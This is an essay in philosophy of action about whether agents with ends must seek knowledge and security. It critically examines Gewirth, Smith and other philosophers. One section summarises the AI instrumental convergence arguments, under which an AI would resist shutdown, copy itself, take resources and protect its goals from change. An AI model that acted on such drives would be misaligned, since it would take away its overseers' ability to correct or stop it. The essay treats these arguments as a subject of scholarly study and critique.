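# Does Having Ends Commit an Agent to Seeking Knowledge and Securing Its Surroundings?

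## What exactly is being claimed?

Instrumental reasoning is working out what to do to get something one wants. Most means serve only some ends. A snow shovel, for example, doesn't help someone learn Portuguese. But a few things seem useful for almost any end, and philosophers have relied on this observation. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds it in Kant, who held that creatures as limited as humans will sometimes need help whatever their ends, and so have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls's theory of justice also relies on it, using the idea of "primary goods" that people have reason to want whatever their idea of a good life.

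Knowledge of how the world works seems useful to everyone, as does a stable and protected environment in which to carry out plans. Some philosophers go further and infer that anything that acts for ends must seek both, simply because of what acting for an end involves. A related worry has shaped the debate about artificial intelligence since 2008, namely that machines with very different goals, some of them quite harmless, would all seek resources and their own survival. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but they need different support.

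### Agents, ends and means

An agent is something that acts for ends, choosing what to do based on how it takes the world to be. A final goal is an end the agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A means is anything that helps bring about an end. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), flicking a switch is a means to lighting a room because it causes the light, registering for a conference is a means to attending it because it fulfils a precondition, and vaccination is a means to completing the school year because it prevents a disease that might get in the way. So protecting a plan from interruption is as much a means as carrying it out.

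An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve an end one has. In Sharadin's example, someone who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella. The reason disappears if the umbrella is full of holes, or if the person would like to get wet. A convergent instrumental reason is one that almost any agent has, almost whatever its final goals. For example, if a magic button granted whoever pressed it one of their goals, nearly everyone would have an instrumental reason to press it.

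The claims are easier to test with two imaginary agents, a gardener who must keep a garden alive for ten years and a bell-ringer who must ring a bell once within the next minute. The bell-ringer is already holding the rope. For now, neither wants anything else.

### The argument, and four things it could mean

Put in steps, the argument from having ends to seeking knowledge and security runs like this:

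1. To pursue an end is to try to bring something about, and one brings things about by means.
2. Means work through causal regularities. Watering keeps plants alive; pulling the rope swings the bell.
3. So choosing means requires knowledge of those regularities.
4. Plans take time to carry out, and meanwhile things can upset them.
5. So carrying out a plan requires surroundings that are stable and protected.
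6. Whoever wills an end must will the means necessary to it, or give up the end.
7. So whoever has ends must will knowledge of causes and secure surroundings.

The principle about willing the necessary means comes from Kant. Christine Korsgaard points out that it should cover the means an agent *believes* necessary, since an agent isn't incoherent for ignoring a requirement it doesn't know about. An agent can also satisfy the principle by giving up the end. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a ruler who intends to stay in power, and believes that this takes killing a rival, need not conclude that he ought to kill him. He can instead give up the end of staying in power, or reconsider the belief. But if knowledge and security are necessary to every end, switching to a different end would not free an agent from the need to pursue them, and it would have to have no ends at all.

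But "must will knowledge and secure surroundings" is a loose conclusion, and people could mean at least four things by it:

- Knowledge and security are conditions of success. An agent without enough of them will fail.
- Every agent has a reason to get them.
- Every agent must aim at them, or else be irrational, or (for constitutivists, who hold that some norms follow from what it is to be an agent) fail to be an agent at all.
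- Every agent will in fact pursue them.

Which claim one needs depends on how one wants to use the argument. Alan Gewirth tried to derive moral rights from what any agent must want, so he needed something like the claim about aims. Forecasting how machines will behave requires the claim about what agents will do.

Knowledge and security are conditions of the bell-ringer's success. If she had no idea what the rope was for, or if someone dragged her away before she pulled it, the bell would stay silent, luck aside. But she has no reason to *get* either of them, because she already knows what the rope does and nobody is coming up the stairs. A medical case in the encyclopedia suggests that she has no reason at all to bolt the door, rather than a small reason outweighed by the time needed to cross the room. In that case, a doctor is certain to give a drug that will relieve a patient's pain. A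 second drug would cancel the effect of the first and then combine with it into a third, which would also relieve the pain. The doctor seems to have no reason to give the second drug, however easy that would be. Bolting the door when nobody is coming seems similar. If there is a small chance that somebody is coming, she does have a small reason to bolt it, and then the time needed matters, because she has less than a minute.

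In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes a case much like the bell-ringer's, in which an artificial agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to improve its own mind or hoard resources, since either would only delay the delivery.

The gardener is a better case for the argument. Over ten years there will be droughts and fungus, and the landlord may sell, so the gardener has reasons to learn about plant disease and to protect his water supply. But he may not have to *aim* at security. Suppose the garden lies inside a large estate whose owner maintains the walls and the reservoir. The garden would die without them, but the gardener doesn't need to think about them.

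This fits the way philosophers usually restrict the principle about means. The principle applies only where the agent believes that the end depends on its intending the means, and intending them now. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may know that it can't be done without causing pain, yet she is not incoherent if she doesn't intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student knows that she will have to submit the final paperwork some day, but she can reasonably wait to form the intention to do so. Likewise, a gardener who expects the fence to rot in year six isn't irrational if he has no plans for it in year one.

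The claim that agents *will* pursue knowledge and security goes further still. Agents don't always do what they have reason to do. John Broome imagines someone in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the only escape is through the open window, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames arrive. Clear-headed agents may also decline to pursue useful things. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time and the risk of failure.

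An agent's other goals can also keep it from pursuing something useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals ("Goal Realization") from the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them ("Goal Pursuit"). He says money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The gardener example therefore depends partly on the supposition that the gardener wants nothing except a living garden. Such a gardener might well divert the village stream to secure his water, but he probably wouldn't if he were also fond of the villagers.

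Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that survival may make an agent more likely to achieve many goals, considered one at a time, but that this doesn't show the agent is likely to protect itself. To conclude that, we would need to know that survival serves the agent's whole set of goals, which requires assumptions about what those goals are and how the agent trades them off.

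The steps about causes and plans establish, at most, that an agent needs *some* knowledge and *some* protection. The bell-ringer already has enough of both, and so does the gardener on the last afternoon of the tenth year, with the plants in good health and rain in the forecast. To get from needing some to seeking more, one has to add that the next piece of knowledge, or the next stretch of fence, would help the agent's prospects more than getting it would hurt them. The seven steps don't include this premise, and whether it is true depends on the agent, its goal and the time it has left.

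### Drives and convergent goals

Omohundro (2009) makes the argument about AI in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk on "The Basic AI Drives". The talk begins with a robot that plays chess. Omohundro argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, because then it couldn't play chess. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The reasoning depends only on the robot taking the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, not on chess or how the robot was built.

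Omohundro also derives a desire for self-knowledge. A system able to rewrite its own software can permanently improve its performance, but a small mistake might permanently change its goals. So it will want to understand itself in detail and clarify its goals before it changes anything. It will usually protect those goals from change too, with a few exceptions. For example, an agent might add to its goals a desire to retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off, and let others see this, to deter them from attacking.

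Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this line of thought into a general thesis. He starts from the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. One therefore can't read off what a highly intelligent machine wants from the fact that it is intelligent. But one may still be able to predict some of its intermediate goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that there are several things whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list has five entries:

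- self-preservation, since an agent that is still around can usually do something for its goal
- keeping one's final goals, since an agent whose goals have changed will stop working for the present ones
- cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning makes for better decisions
- better technology, which turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values
- resources, which nearly any project can use.

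Bostrom says his treatment shares Omohundro's underlying idea but differs in some substantial ways. He also objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing would cause trouble for nearly everything else they care about, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file.

Bostrom's list has no separate entry for knowledge or for a secure environment. He covers knowledge under cognitive enhancement, where he adds that agents will tend to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. Security is spread over several entries. Survival protects the agent, and keeping its goals protects the project from the agent's later self. Under resources, Bostrom mentions backup systems and perimeter defences. An agent can increase one kind of security without increasing another. For example, a gardener who endows a trust to look after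 his plot when he is dead makes the garden safer without doing anything for his own survival.

Bostrom qualifies his case for knowledge in several ways. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence and knowledge. Learning takes time and effort, and storing what one has learned also takes resources, so an agent might prefer to know less. Some agents have final goals that involve being ignorant of certain facts, and others face strategic situations in which knowing less is an advantage. Even inconsistent beliefs may do little harm. A clever bookmaker can exploit someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but people who never bet lose little by it. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less.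 He expects cognitive enhancement to have very high value in one special case, that of an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

He makes a stronger claim about safeguards. He thinks that, with mature technology, an agent that cared only about one small region of space might go on strengthening its defences indefinitely, even at steeply declining returns, because the resources for doing so would keep getting easier to obtain. An agent that wanted just 32 paperclips might go on checking that it had made 32, so long as it had nothing better to do, since it could still correct a miscount. The bell-ringer has no such reason to keep checking once her minute is over, because she can no longer change whether the bell rang in it.

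### Likely for most, or necessary for all

The bell-ringer doesn't refute Bostrom, because he claims only that agents with a wide range of goals are likely to behave as he predicts. Even his argument for self-preservation begins with a goal that "extends some way into the future". As Sharadin points out, producing one possible goal that gives an agent no reason for the predicted behaviour isn't enough to show that Bostrom is mistaken. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a convergent instrumental goal as one that *most* final goals make it rational to pursue, so an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. To undermine a claim like that, a critic has to show that the exceptions are common, or that the AI systems people build will be among them.

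A single clear exception would refute a claim based on the nature of agency. If having ends as such commits an agent to seeking knowledge and security, then the bell-ringer is committed too. The advantage of such an argument, if it worked, is that it would cover every agent, so no one would have to ask what was typical.

One of Gallow's results shows how hard this is to achieve from instrumental rationality alone. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first act more rational, and infinitely many others make the second more rational. Gallow notes that this doesn't contradict Bostrom, who said "likely". But it does rule out the strongest necessity claim, that every rational agent, whatever it desires, would choose the safer or better-informed course whenever one was available. An agent that chose otherwise could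 still have *some* reason to take that course. A narrower necessity claim also survives. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), when a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, shutting it down early lowers attainment "by entailment", though showing that the agent counts this as a loss requires a further premise.

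## Must anyone who has ends want the general means of pursuing them?

Several philosophers have argued that some means are so general that anyone who has ends must want them. Sharadin finds versions of this idea in Korsgaard and in Mark Schroeder's theory of reasons, but the most detailed attempt to prove it is Alan Gewirth's, which has two well-known forerunners.

### Kant's talents and Rawls's primary goods

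Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, imagines a man with a talent that could make him useful in many ways. The man is comfortably off and would rather enjoy himself than develop it. Kant tests this policy by asking whether the man could will that everyone follow it, as though it were a law of nature. Kant grants that a world in which everyone neglected their talents could exist, but he thinks the man can't *will* such a world, because a rational being necessarily wills the development of all its faculties, which serve it "for all kinds of possible aims".

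The example is one of four that Kant uses to show how familiar duties depend on a single moral principle. He isn't advising the man on how to get what he wants. That would be odd advice, since the man already has what he wants, and his talents would serve only aims he might have had. A few pages earlier, Kant says we can always escape a rule about means by giving up the aim, and the idle man has given up, or never had, every aim his talent would serve. So Kant needs some further reason why a rational being must will the means to merely possible aims, and he doesn't give one in this passage. According to an editor's note to the English translation, he later based the duty of self-development on a different idea, that humanity is an end in itself. On that view, he doesn't have to show that the man's aims require the talent.

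Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, uses general means for a different purpose, to identify who has least. He holds that social inequalities should benefit those people, but it is very hard to compare how satisfied different people are, so he compares their shares of primary goods. These are things that a rational person supposedly wants whatever else he wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of one's own worth. People who have more of them can generally expect more success in carrying out their plans. Rawls doesn't list safety as a primary good, but he treats public order and security similarly, as things that help everyone to further their aims.

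In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls his original account of primary goods a serious weakness of the book. It left unclear whether something is a primary good because of human psychology or because of a moral ideal of the person. He chose the ideal and redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life. That may be right for a theory of justice, but it is no longer a claim about agents in general, and it doesn't apply to the bell-ringer, who has one minute and one goal.

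Rawls also has imaginary parties choose the principles of justice without knowing their own ends. Such a person has an obvious reason to want all-purpose means, but the reason may disappear when she finds out what she wants. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, regards the concerns of such an agent as irrelevant. Gewirth instead begins with an agent who already has some particular purpose, and asks what else the agent must value because of it. Regan prefers this starting point, although he thinks Gewirth's argument fails.

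### Gewirth's necessary goods

Gewirth set out the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He was looking for a moral principle that no agent could reject without self-contradiction. In the version given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, the first part runs as follows:

1. An agent acts voluntarily, by its own unforced choice, and for a purpose.
2. It therefore regards that purpose as good, at least in the sense of being worth achieving.
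3. Whatever their purposes, agents need certain abilities and conditions. Without them they couldn't act at all, or would be unlikely to succeed. Gewirth groups these under "freedom" and "well-being".
4. Every agent wants to succeed, since that is the point of acting.
5. So every agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods. They are goods because the agent values them, and necessary because no agent can do without them.

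"Good" has a very weak sense here. A burglar thinks burglary worth doing, and a glutton may eat and drink as much as he can while knowing it will ruin his health. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the third step with a mountain climber, a student writing a dissertation, a chess player and someone growing tomatoes. They need different skills and equipment, but all need to be alive, reasonably healthy and in control of what they do.

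Gewirth claims at this point only that an agent must, from its own point of view, treat freedom and well-being as good, not that they really are good. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, he replies to a critic by stressing that the agent who concludes "I must have freedom and well-being" is making a demand, not just a detached remark about means and ends. So he is defending something stronger than the claim that freedom and well-being are conditions of success.

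From here Gewirth argues that an agent must claim a *right* to freedom and well-being, because it can't accept that others may take them away. He then argues that it must grant every other agent the same right, since its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes. Most critics attack these later steps. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, thinks that claims to rights make sense only where a society has rules that establish them. But he accepts the earlier step, that a rational agent must want a certain measure of freedom and well-being, which leaves open how much.

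Knowledge and security are spread across Gewirth's necessary goods. Freedom includes some of each, because Gewirth defines it as the ability to control one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice, which violence, coercion and deception can take away. Well-being has three levels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy and *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (Beyleveld 2011) give different examples of them. Beyleveld also wrote a book-length reconstruction of the argument, which Gewirth endorsed.

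- *Basic* well-being is what an agent needs in order to act at all. Both sources list life, health, mental equilibrium, food and shelter.
- *Nonsubtractive* well-being is what keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking. For the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy this means not suffering theft, broken promises, malicious slander or generally unsafe conditions of life and work. Beyleveld lists accurate information and being able to rely on promises.
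- *Additive* well-being is what allows an agent's abilities to grow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists self-esteem, virtues such as prudence and courage, education, income and wealth. Beyleveld lists access to new information and opportunities to learn new skills.

Safe conditions and accurate information therefore sit mostly on the middle level, among the nonsubtractive goods, which protect what the agent already has. Learning something new is on the top level, among the additive goods. Making one's surroundings safer than they are now would presumably also be additive, like acquiring wealth, although neither source mentions it. Only the basic goods are needed for acting at all, while the other two levels are needed for acting *successfully*. An argument that agents must seek knowledge, as opposed to keeping what they have, relies on the additive goods, which are the easiest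 to imagine an agent doing without.

The lists also don't settle what the generic conditions of agency are. Beyleveld says that his examples are only illustrations and that identifying the conditions takes careful analysis. The argument relies only on the abstract idea of a generic condition, which is anything whose absence would harm an agent's ability to pursue or achieve its purposes, either at once or after a while, whatever those purposes were. A proof that agents must value the generic conditions would therefore leave open whether new information is among them. "After a while" can also mean very different lengths of time. Ten years without any new information would badly hamper almost anyone, but the bell-ringer has only a minute, and going without it for that long does her no harm.

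### Beyleveld's proviso

Beyleveld calls the first part of the argument Stage I and states it for a representative agent, Albert. Albert must accept the principle about willing the necessary means. If he rejected it, he would fail to understand what it is to be an agent, since the point of acting is to achieve one's purposes. If Albert thinks he needs certain things to pursue or achieve his purposes, whatever these might be, then he must accept that he ought, for the sake of his own purposes, to defend his possession of those things.

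The claim that an agent "must accept" something is about consistency. Beyleveld explains in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation* that an agent can fail to do what it must accept it ought to do and still be an agent. He likewise reads Kant's remark that whoever wills the end wills the means as a statement of what people ought to do, because it would be false as a description of how they behave. Stage I is thus an argument about what agents ought to defend, and it does not show that they will defend it.

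It also comes with a proviso. Albert must accept that he ought to defend the generic conditions of his agency "unless I am willing to accept generic damage to my capacity to act". For Beyleveld, this means Albert doesn't contradict himself if he leaves his agency undefended, damages it, or even ends it, provided that he understands and accepts what this means for his ability to act. He may also live by a worldview on which other obligations always come before his own welfare.

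The proviso weakens the conclusion a good deal. Besides taking the means or giving up the end, an agent can keep the end and accept damage to their general ability to act, because such damage often leaves a particular end within reach. Beyleveld words the proviso as he does partly because some generic conditions aren't necessary for acting at all and only improve the general chances of success. People often accept this kind of damage. A miner might ruin his lungs to pay for his daughter's schooling without being confused about what it is to be an agent.

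Suppose the bell-ringer learns that the tower stairs will collapse as soon as the bell swings, leaving her stranded for good. She wants nothing except that the bell ring within the minute, so she can accept this without losing anything she cares about. She still ought to keep hold of the rope, but only because she wants to ring the bell. Albert's general principle gives her no further reason. If someone offers to spend the minute teaching her to read music, she can say no. At most, Stage I requires her to understand that she is passing up a useful ability.

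Damage matters more to the gardener, because if he loses his sight or his savings in year two, the garden may not survive until year ten. He is vulnerable in this way because his project is long and things can go wrong with it, not simply because he has one. His reasons to protect himself also depend on exactly what the project is. Regan borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams between projects we want to stay alive to complete and those we care about only for as long as we live. Giving one's children a good start in life is usually the first kind, while eating at every three-star restaurant in France might be the second. If the gardener wants the garden to last ten years no matter what, he has a reason to look after himself or train a successor, but wanting only to keep it going for as long as he happens to be around gives him no reason to be around longer.

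Regan considers Joan, who wants to end her life. Gewirth allows that suicide can be permissible, but holds that even Joan must value some of her own abilities. She has to be alive to act, but Regan thinks that whether she must value being alive depends on what she wants. If she wants only to be dead, she need not value being alive, even as a means, because if she weren't alive her goal would already be achieved. If she wants the act for its own sake, she must value being alive, but only until she has acted. In both cases she accepts complete damage to her agency, which Beyleveld's proviso allows.

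Regan concludes from this case that an agent who wants something doesn't have to value a condition merely because it is necessary for her to *act* to achieve it. The same is true in less extreme cases. If the bell-ringer wants the bell to ring and doesn't mind who rings it, and the verger is on his way up to ring it anyway, she has no need to protect her own ability to pull the rope, though she would if she wanted to ring it herself.

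### Must an agent think its purpose is good?

In his second step, Gewirth claims that agents regard their purposes as good. Piper denies this in *The Problem of Moral Justification*. People sometimes pursue goals that they find contemptible, and feel contempt for themselves as they do so. They may also regard a goal neutrally, without finding it interesting. Purposes don't always come from desires either, since people also take on goals because of resolutions, events or other people. Even when a purpose does come from a desire, Piper argues, desiring something doesn't amount to judging it good, because desiring is a psychological event and judging is an intellectual one. If agents don't have to value their purposes, they don't have to value freedom and well-being as conditions of achieving them.

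Beyleveld answers this by using "values" in a weak sense. When he says that Albert "values" his purpose, he means only that Albert has a positive attitude towards it that he doesn't feel compelled to have, and that is strong enough to get him to act. Albert may still believe that he ought not to do it. This seems to be all the argument needs, because a smoker who despises smoking still needs a lighter, and the principle about means applies to the ends people pursue, whether or not they admire them.

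But then the means have value only in the same thin sense. The smoker values the lighter in that he is ready to get up and look for it, and he stops valuing it once he stops wanting to smoke. If an agent's freedom and well-being are good only in this way, its commitment to them is no stronger or more lasting than its commitment to whatever it is pursuing at the time, whereas the term "necessary goods" suggests something more permanent.

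### This purpose, or purposes in general

The most damaging objection is to the move from what agents generally need to what a particular agent must want. Regan imagines Zeke, whose sole purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the rituals Baal has commanded. Zeke apparently needs to be able to get himself to perform the rituals, and needs other people not to stop him. He doesn't seem to need the freedom to worship Marduk, a rival god. But Gewirth holds that all agents must value the same broad freedom, so he has to show that Zeke values the freedom to worship Marduk too.

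His reply, which Beyleveld also defends, is that freedom can't be divided up this way. The ability to choose to worship Baal is just the ability to choose, so Zeke can't value it without valuing the ability to choose Marduk. Regan grants that this has some initial plausibility for a person's inner capacity to choose, though he rejects it in the end. He finds it completely implausible for freedom from outside interference, since many legal systems have allowed the worship of one god and punished the worship of another.

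Zeke may not even need the inner capacity. Suppose Baal cares only that certain human bodies make certain movements at certain times. Zeke might then be content to let the high priests move his body through electrodes in his brain. If the priests were always attentive, their control would be more reliable than his own willpower, but he would no longer be an agent. Regan answers that Zeke might not care. Although he is an agent now, he need not want to remain one if his purpose would be served just as well without his agency.

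An agent can also need some knowledge without needing all of it, although some kinds are hard to separate. Zeke has to know the rituals and the dates of the festivals, but not botany. If he learns to read so that he can study the liturgy, he will also be able to read about botany, so a means to his one purpose will happen to serve many others. Regan allows for this when he notes that the freedom an agent needs for its actual purposes may or may not be broad enough to support other purposes. Protection varies in the same way. A wall around the temple protects whatever people do inside it, while a guard with orders to admit only Baal's worshippers protects just one activity.

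An agent with a single goal can still need a great deal. Regan also describes a woman whose only final goal is to stop the Three Gorges Dam from being built. He accepts that an open-ended range of abilities might help her, and that she will want a great many of them if she could have them without giving anything up. But she has no reason to want abilities that could only help someone build the dam. Her needs are broad because her opponents are powerful and she can't tell in advance what will work. The gardener's needs are broad for similar reasons. He might want to learn about soil chemistry, drainage and property law, any of which could save the garden, but he has no reason to learn Portuguese.

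Regan thinks that Gewirth's mistake comes from an ambiguity in phrases such as "whatever its purposes are". He agrees that whatever purposes an agent has, it regards them as good, but it doesn't follow that the agent thinks, "My purposes are good, whatever they are." Zeke thinks that worshipping Baal is good because of what it is, and he wouldn't say the same of anything else he might have chosen. Beyleveld uses a similar phrase in his statement of Stage I, where Albert ought to defend the generic conditions for his purposes, "whatever they might be". This could mean that Albert ought to defend what his purposes require, and that the same goes for an agent with any other purposes. Or it could mean that he ought to defend what he would need for purposes he doesn't have. Only the first reading follows from the principle about means.

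Bernard Williams charged Gewirth's defenders with describing an abstraction, complaining that nobody can be a rational agent and nothing more. Beyleveld replies that Albert can't think of himself as the particular agent he is without also thinking of himself as a member of the class of agents, and vice versa. That seems true, but Albert can recognise that he belongs to a class without wanting everything its members usually need. Zeke can agree that he is an agent, and that agents with many purposes need broad freedom, and still point out that he has only one purpose.

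### Present purposes and future ones

Perhaps Zeke should care about more than his present purpose, because he may not always have it. Gewirth says that people claim freedom and well-being as *prospective* agents, who look ahead, as well as present ones. Regan agrees that most purposes take time, so an agent needs to be able to do some things tomorrow for the sake of what it wants today. But he sees no reason why having one purpose now should commit an agent to valuing the means to whatever purposes replace it.

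Zeke may even have a reason not to value general-purpose abilities. He thinks that worshipping Marduk is an abomination, so if he suspects that he might convert one day, he may welcome a compulsion to worship Baal as protection against his own change of mind. Bostrom expects capable agents to guard their final goals against change for much the same reason. An agent that protects its goals in this way may make itself less able to pursue other goals, so its present purposes can give it a reason not to keep general-purpose abilities.

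Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, defends Gewirth by appealing to prudence. A prudent person knows that she may want different things in future, and wants to be able to achieve those too. She therefore identifies with agents in general, and not only with those who share her particular roles, such as carpenters or mountaineers, and she wants what agents in general need. Bauhn draws on Aristotle, who thought that a prudent man deliberates about the good life as a whole and not just about one part of it, such as his health.

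A prudent agent would want both knowledge and security. Following Gewirth, Bauhn says that such an agent asks which of her possible ends are most worth pursuing, given her abilities and deepest aspirations. To answer that, she has to know about herself and her natural and social surroundings. She will also want to make sure that nobody will ever enslave, coerce or manipulate her, and that she keeps the conditions she needs to preserve what she has achieved and realise new purposes.

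This plausibly explains why many people want an education and a safe place to live before they have decided what to do with either. But it works because they expect to live for a long time, don't know exactly what they will want, and care now about whether they will get it. An agent can have a purpose without meeting any of these conditions. The bell-ringer isn't imprudent to ignore purposes she will never have. Zeke does expect a long life, but he doesn't want his future self to succeed at worshipping Marduk.

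Regan doubts that even ordinary people care about their future purposes in the unlimited way that Gewirth requires. Regan's example is Zelda, a more tolerant worshipper of Baal, who can imagine turning to Marduk some day and wants to be free to do so. But she thinks that only a lunatic or a psychopath could worship Dagon, and she has no interest in protecting her ability to do that. One could object that Zelda might be wrong about Dagon, and that a reasonable person would leave herself free to act on better beliefs. Regan replies that Zelda will be just as fallible later, and that she could reasonably judge that any future conversion to Dagon would more likely come from an error than from a discovery.

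Keeping one's options open can also mean giving up worthwhile pursuits. Gewirth wrote that an agent's well-being consists mainly in its general abilities, not its particular purposes, and he gave smoking as an example of a purpose that harms those abilities. Regan points out that training to become a great dancer also prevents a person from developing many other abilities. If someone should give up smoking because it might interfere with purposes she hasn't thought of yet, then it seems she should give up dancing too, which Regan finds ludicrous. The dancer example is also a problem for Kant's claim that a rational being wills the development of *all* its faculties. Nobody has time to develop all of them, so anyone who wants to become very good at something has to neglect other talents.

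One response would be to make concern for one's future powers part of what it is to be an agent, as Michael Smith and Korsgaard do in different ways. Gewirth's argument starts instead from an agent who has some purpose. Regan concludes that the argument can be rescued only by assuming that the agent also wants to be free to pursue its future projects, whatever they turn out to be. The argument then applies only to agents who want this, and Regan thinks that many or most actual agents don't.

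## Are knowing the world and keeping one's powers part of being an agent?

Gewirth's argument seems to work only for agents who already care about what they will be able to do later. Constitutivists try to remove this condition. They hold that some aims or standards come with being an agent, so nothing could act for ends and be free of them.

Their usual illustration is chess. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, points out that someone who isn't trying to checkmate the opponent isn't playing chess. Checkmate is a constitutive aim because having that aim is part of what makes the activity chess. A player can still pursue it badly. Luca Ferrero notes in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) that a foolish move handing the opponent an easy win is still a chess move, whereas moving a rook diagonally isn't.

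For a chess player, a good night's sleep before the match is only a means to winning, so a player whose opponent has already resigned can do without it. The aim of checkmate doesn't depend on being useful for something else in the game, and a player can't give it up and keep playing. If knowledge and security are like sleep, they are useful means that some agents will have no use for. If they are like checkmate, even the bell-ringer has to want them during her minute, whether or not they help her ring the bell.

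Michael Smith's version of constitutivism comes closest to this conclusion, but his claim is slightly different from the one about chess. He argues that an *ideal* agent must want to keep its powers, so an agent that doesn't want to is still an agent, though a worse one.

### Smith's ideal agent

Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, begins with Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals reliably without getting caught. Pebbles and clouds have no such standard, since no pebble is better than another at being a pebble.

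Smith thinks agents are like toasters and burglars in this respect. An agent is something that can realise its final goals, which Smith calls final desires, by acting on its beliefs. It needs true beliefs to do this reliably. So a good agent is good at knowing its world and at realising its desires in it. An ideal agent does both as well as possible, and does so "robustly", meaning it would still do so if its desires or circumstances were different.

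So far, an ideal agent could want anything. David Hume thought that reason can't criticise final desires, only the beliefs that go with them. Smith replies that an agent's ability to realise its desires can conflict with its ability to know the world. Suppose a widow wants, for its own sake, to believe that her husband was faithful. If she is ideally good at realising her desires, she will believe it whether or not it is true, but if she is ideally good at knowing the world, her belief will depend on whether it is true. She can't do both, so Smith concludes that Hume's picture of the ideal agent contradicts itself.

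A follower of Hume could answer that knowing and getting what one wants are separate achievements, and that even the best agent must sometimes sacrifice one to the other. Smith would accept this if there were no better account, but he thinks a less divided mind would be more ideal. He proposes giving the agent an extra final desire not to interfere with its own ability to know the world, stronger than any wish to hold a particular belief. The widow would then look at the evidence. Smith supports this with an argument to the best explanation, saying that he can think of nothing else that would unify an agent's mind as well.

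He then extends the desire to the future. Someone who arranges to deceive herself next year seems no more ideal than someone who deceives herself today. So an ideal agent will leave her later self free to find things out, and will do what she can now to make sure she will still be able to. Smith applies the same reasoning to realising desires. In his view, an agent is less than ideal if he sets traps to stop his future self acting on desires he doesn't have yet, or if he doesn't care that he will soon be unable to get what he wants, because in either case he isn't the way he must be now to be ideal later.

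Smith finally extends the argument to other people. An agent directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She can only influence those of her later self, much as she can influence those of her neighbours, so Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for her to protect her own later abilities and ignore everyone else's. He concludes that all ideal agents share two final desires, which he calls the desires "to help and not interfere".

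These desires matter to ordinary agents because, on Smith's theory of reasons, what is good relative to an agent is whatever that agent's ideal counterpart would want. So everyone has a reason to help and not interfere, including people who would rather not. Smith derives familiar duties from this. A young man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and can't be bothered to go has given her a false belief and spoiled her chance of a pleasant evening. A father who teaches his daughter that books are full of useless information has failed to equip her to know the world.

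Smith's more recent papers rely less on the conflict between knowing and wanting and more on robustness. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) compares theories of the ideal agent by how much they assume and how secure they make the agent's success. Hume's ideal agent does poorly on security, since it may be acting well today only because it happened not to want to undermine itself yesterday. A standing desire to keep its abilities, along with enough self-control for the days when that desire fails, would protect it better. Smith's example of self-control is a man who pinches himself whenever he notices that he isn't inclined to do what he has most reason to do.

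Other agents are a danger for the same reason. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith, 2025) argues that an agent's abilities are fragile if its neighbours merely happen not to feel like deceiving or obstructing it. An ideal agent therefore has to live among other ideal agents, who want to help and not interfere, and have the self-control to do so. This would make it "as invulnerable as any finite being could be" to losing its powers.

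### How close this comes to seeking knowledge and security

If Smith is right, an ideal agent has an intrinsic desire to remain able to know the world and to protect its abilities. That is much closer to the conclusion about knowledge and security than anything the usefulness of means can establish. But wanting to stay able to find things out is different from wanting to find them out. A gardener who looks after his eyesight but never reads about fungus has still preserved his ability to learn.

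Smith would probably say that this gardener falls short in another way, because an ideal agent also *exercises* its capacity to know. But the desires Smith derives are to preserve this capacity and to avoid obstructing it. He says that agents need true beliefs because they act on their beliefs to get what they want. This gives the gardener only the instrumental reason he already had to read about fungus.

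Smith's view also has an odd consequence for people who prefer not to know something. Someone reading a detective novel may not want to know who the murderer is until the last chapter. If her ideal counterpart has an overriding desire not to get in the way of knowledge, it seems she should turn to the end at once. Smith might say that waiting doesn't harm her *capacity* to know, which is plausible. But then the argument supports few conclusions about how much an agent should learn.

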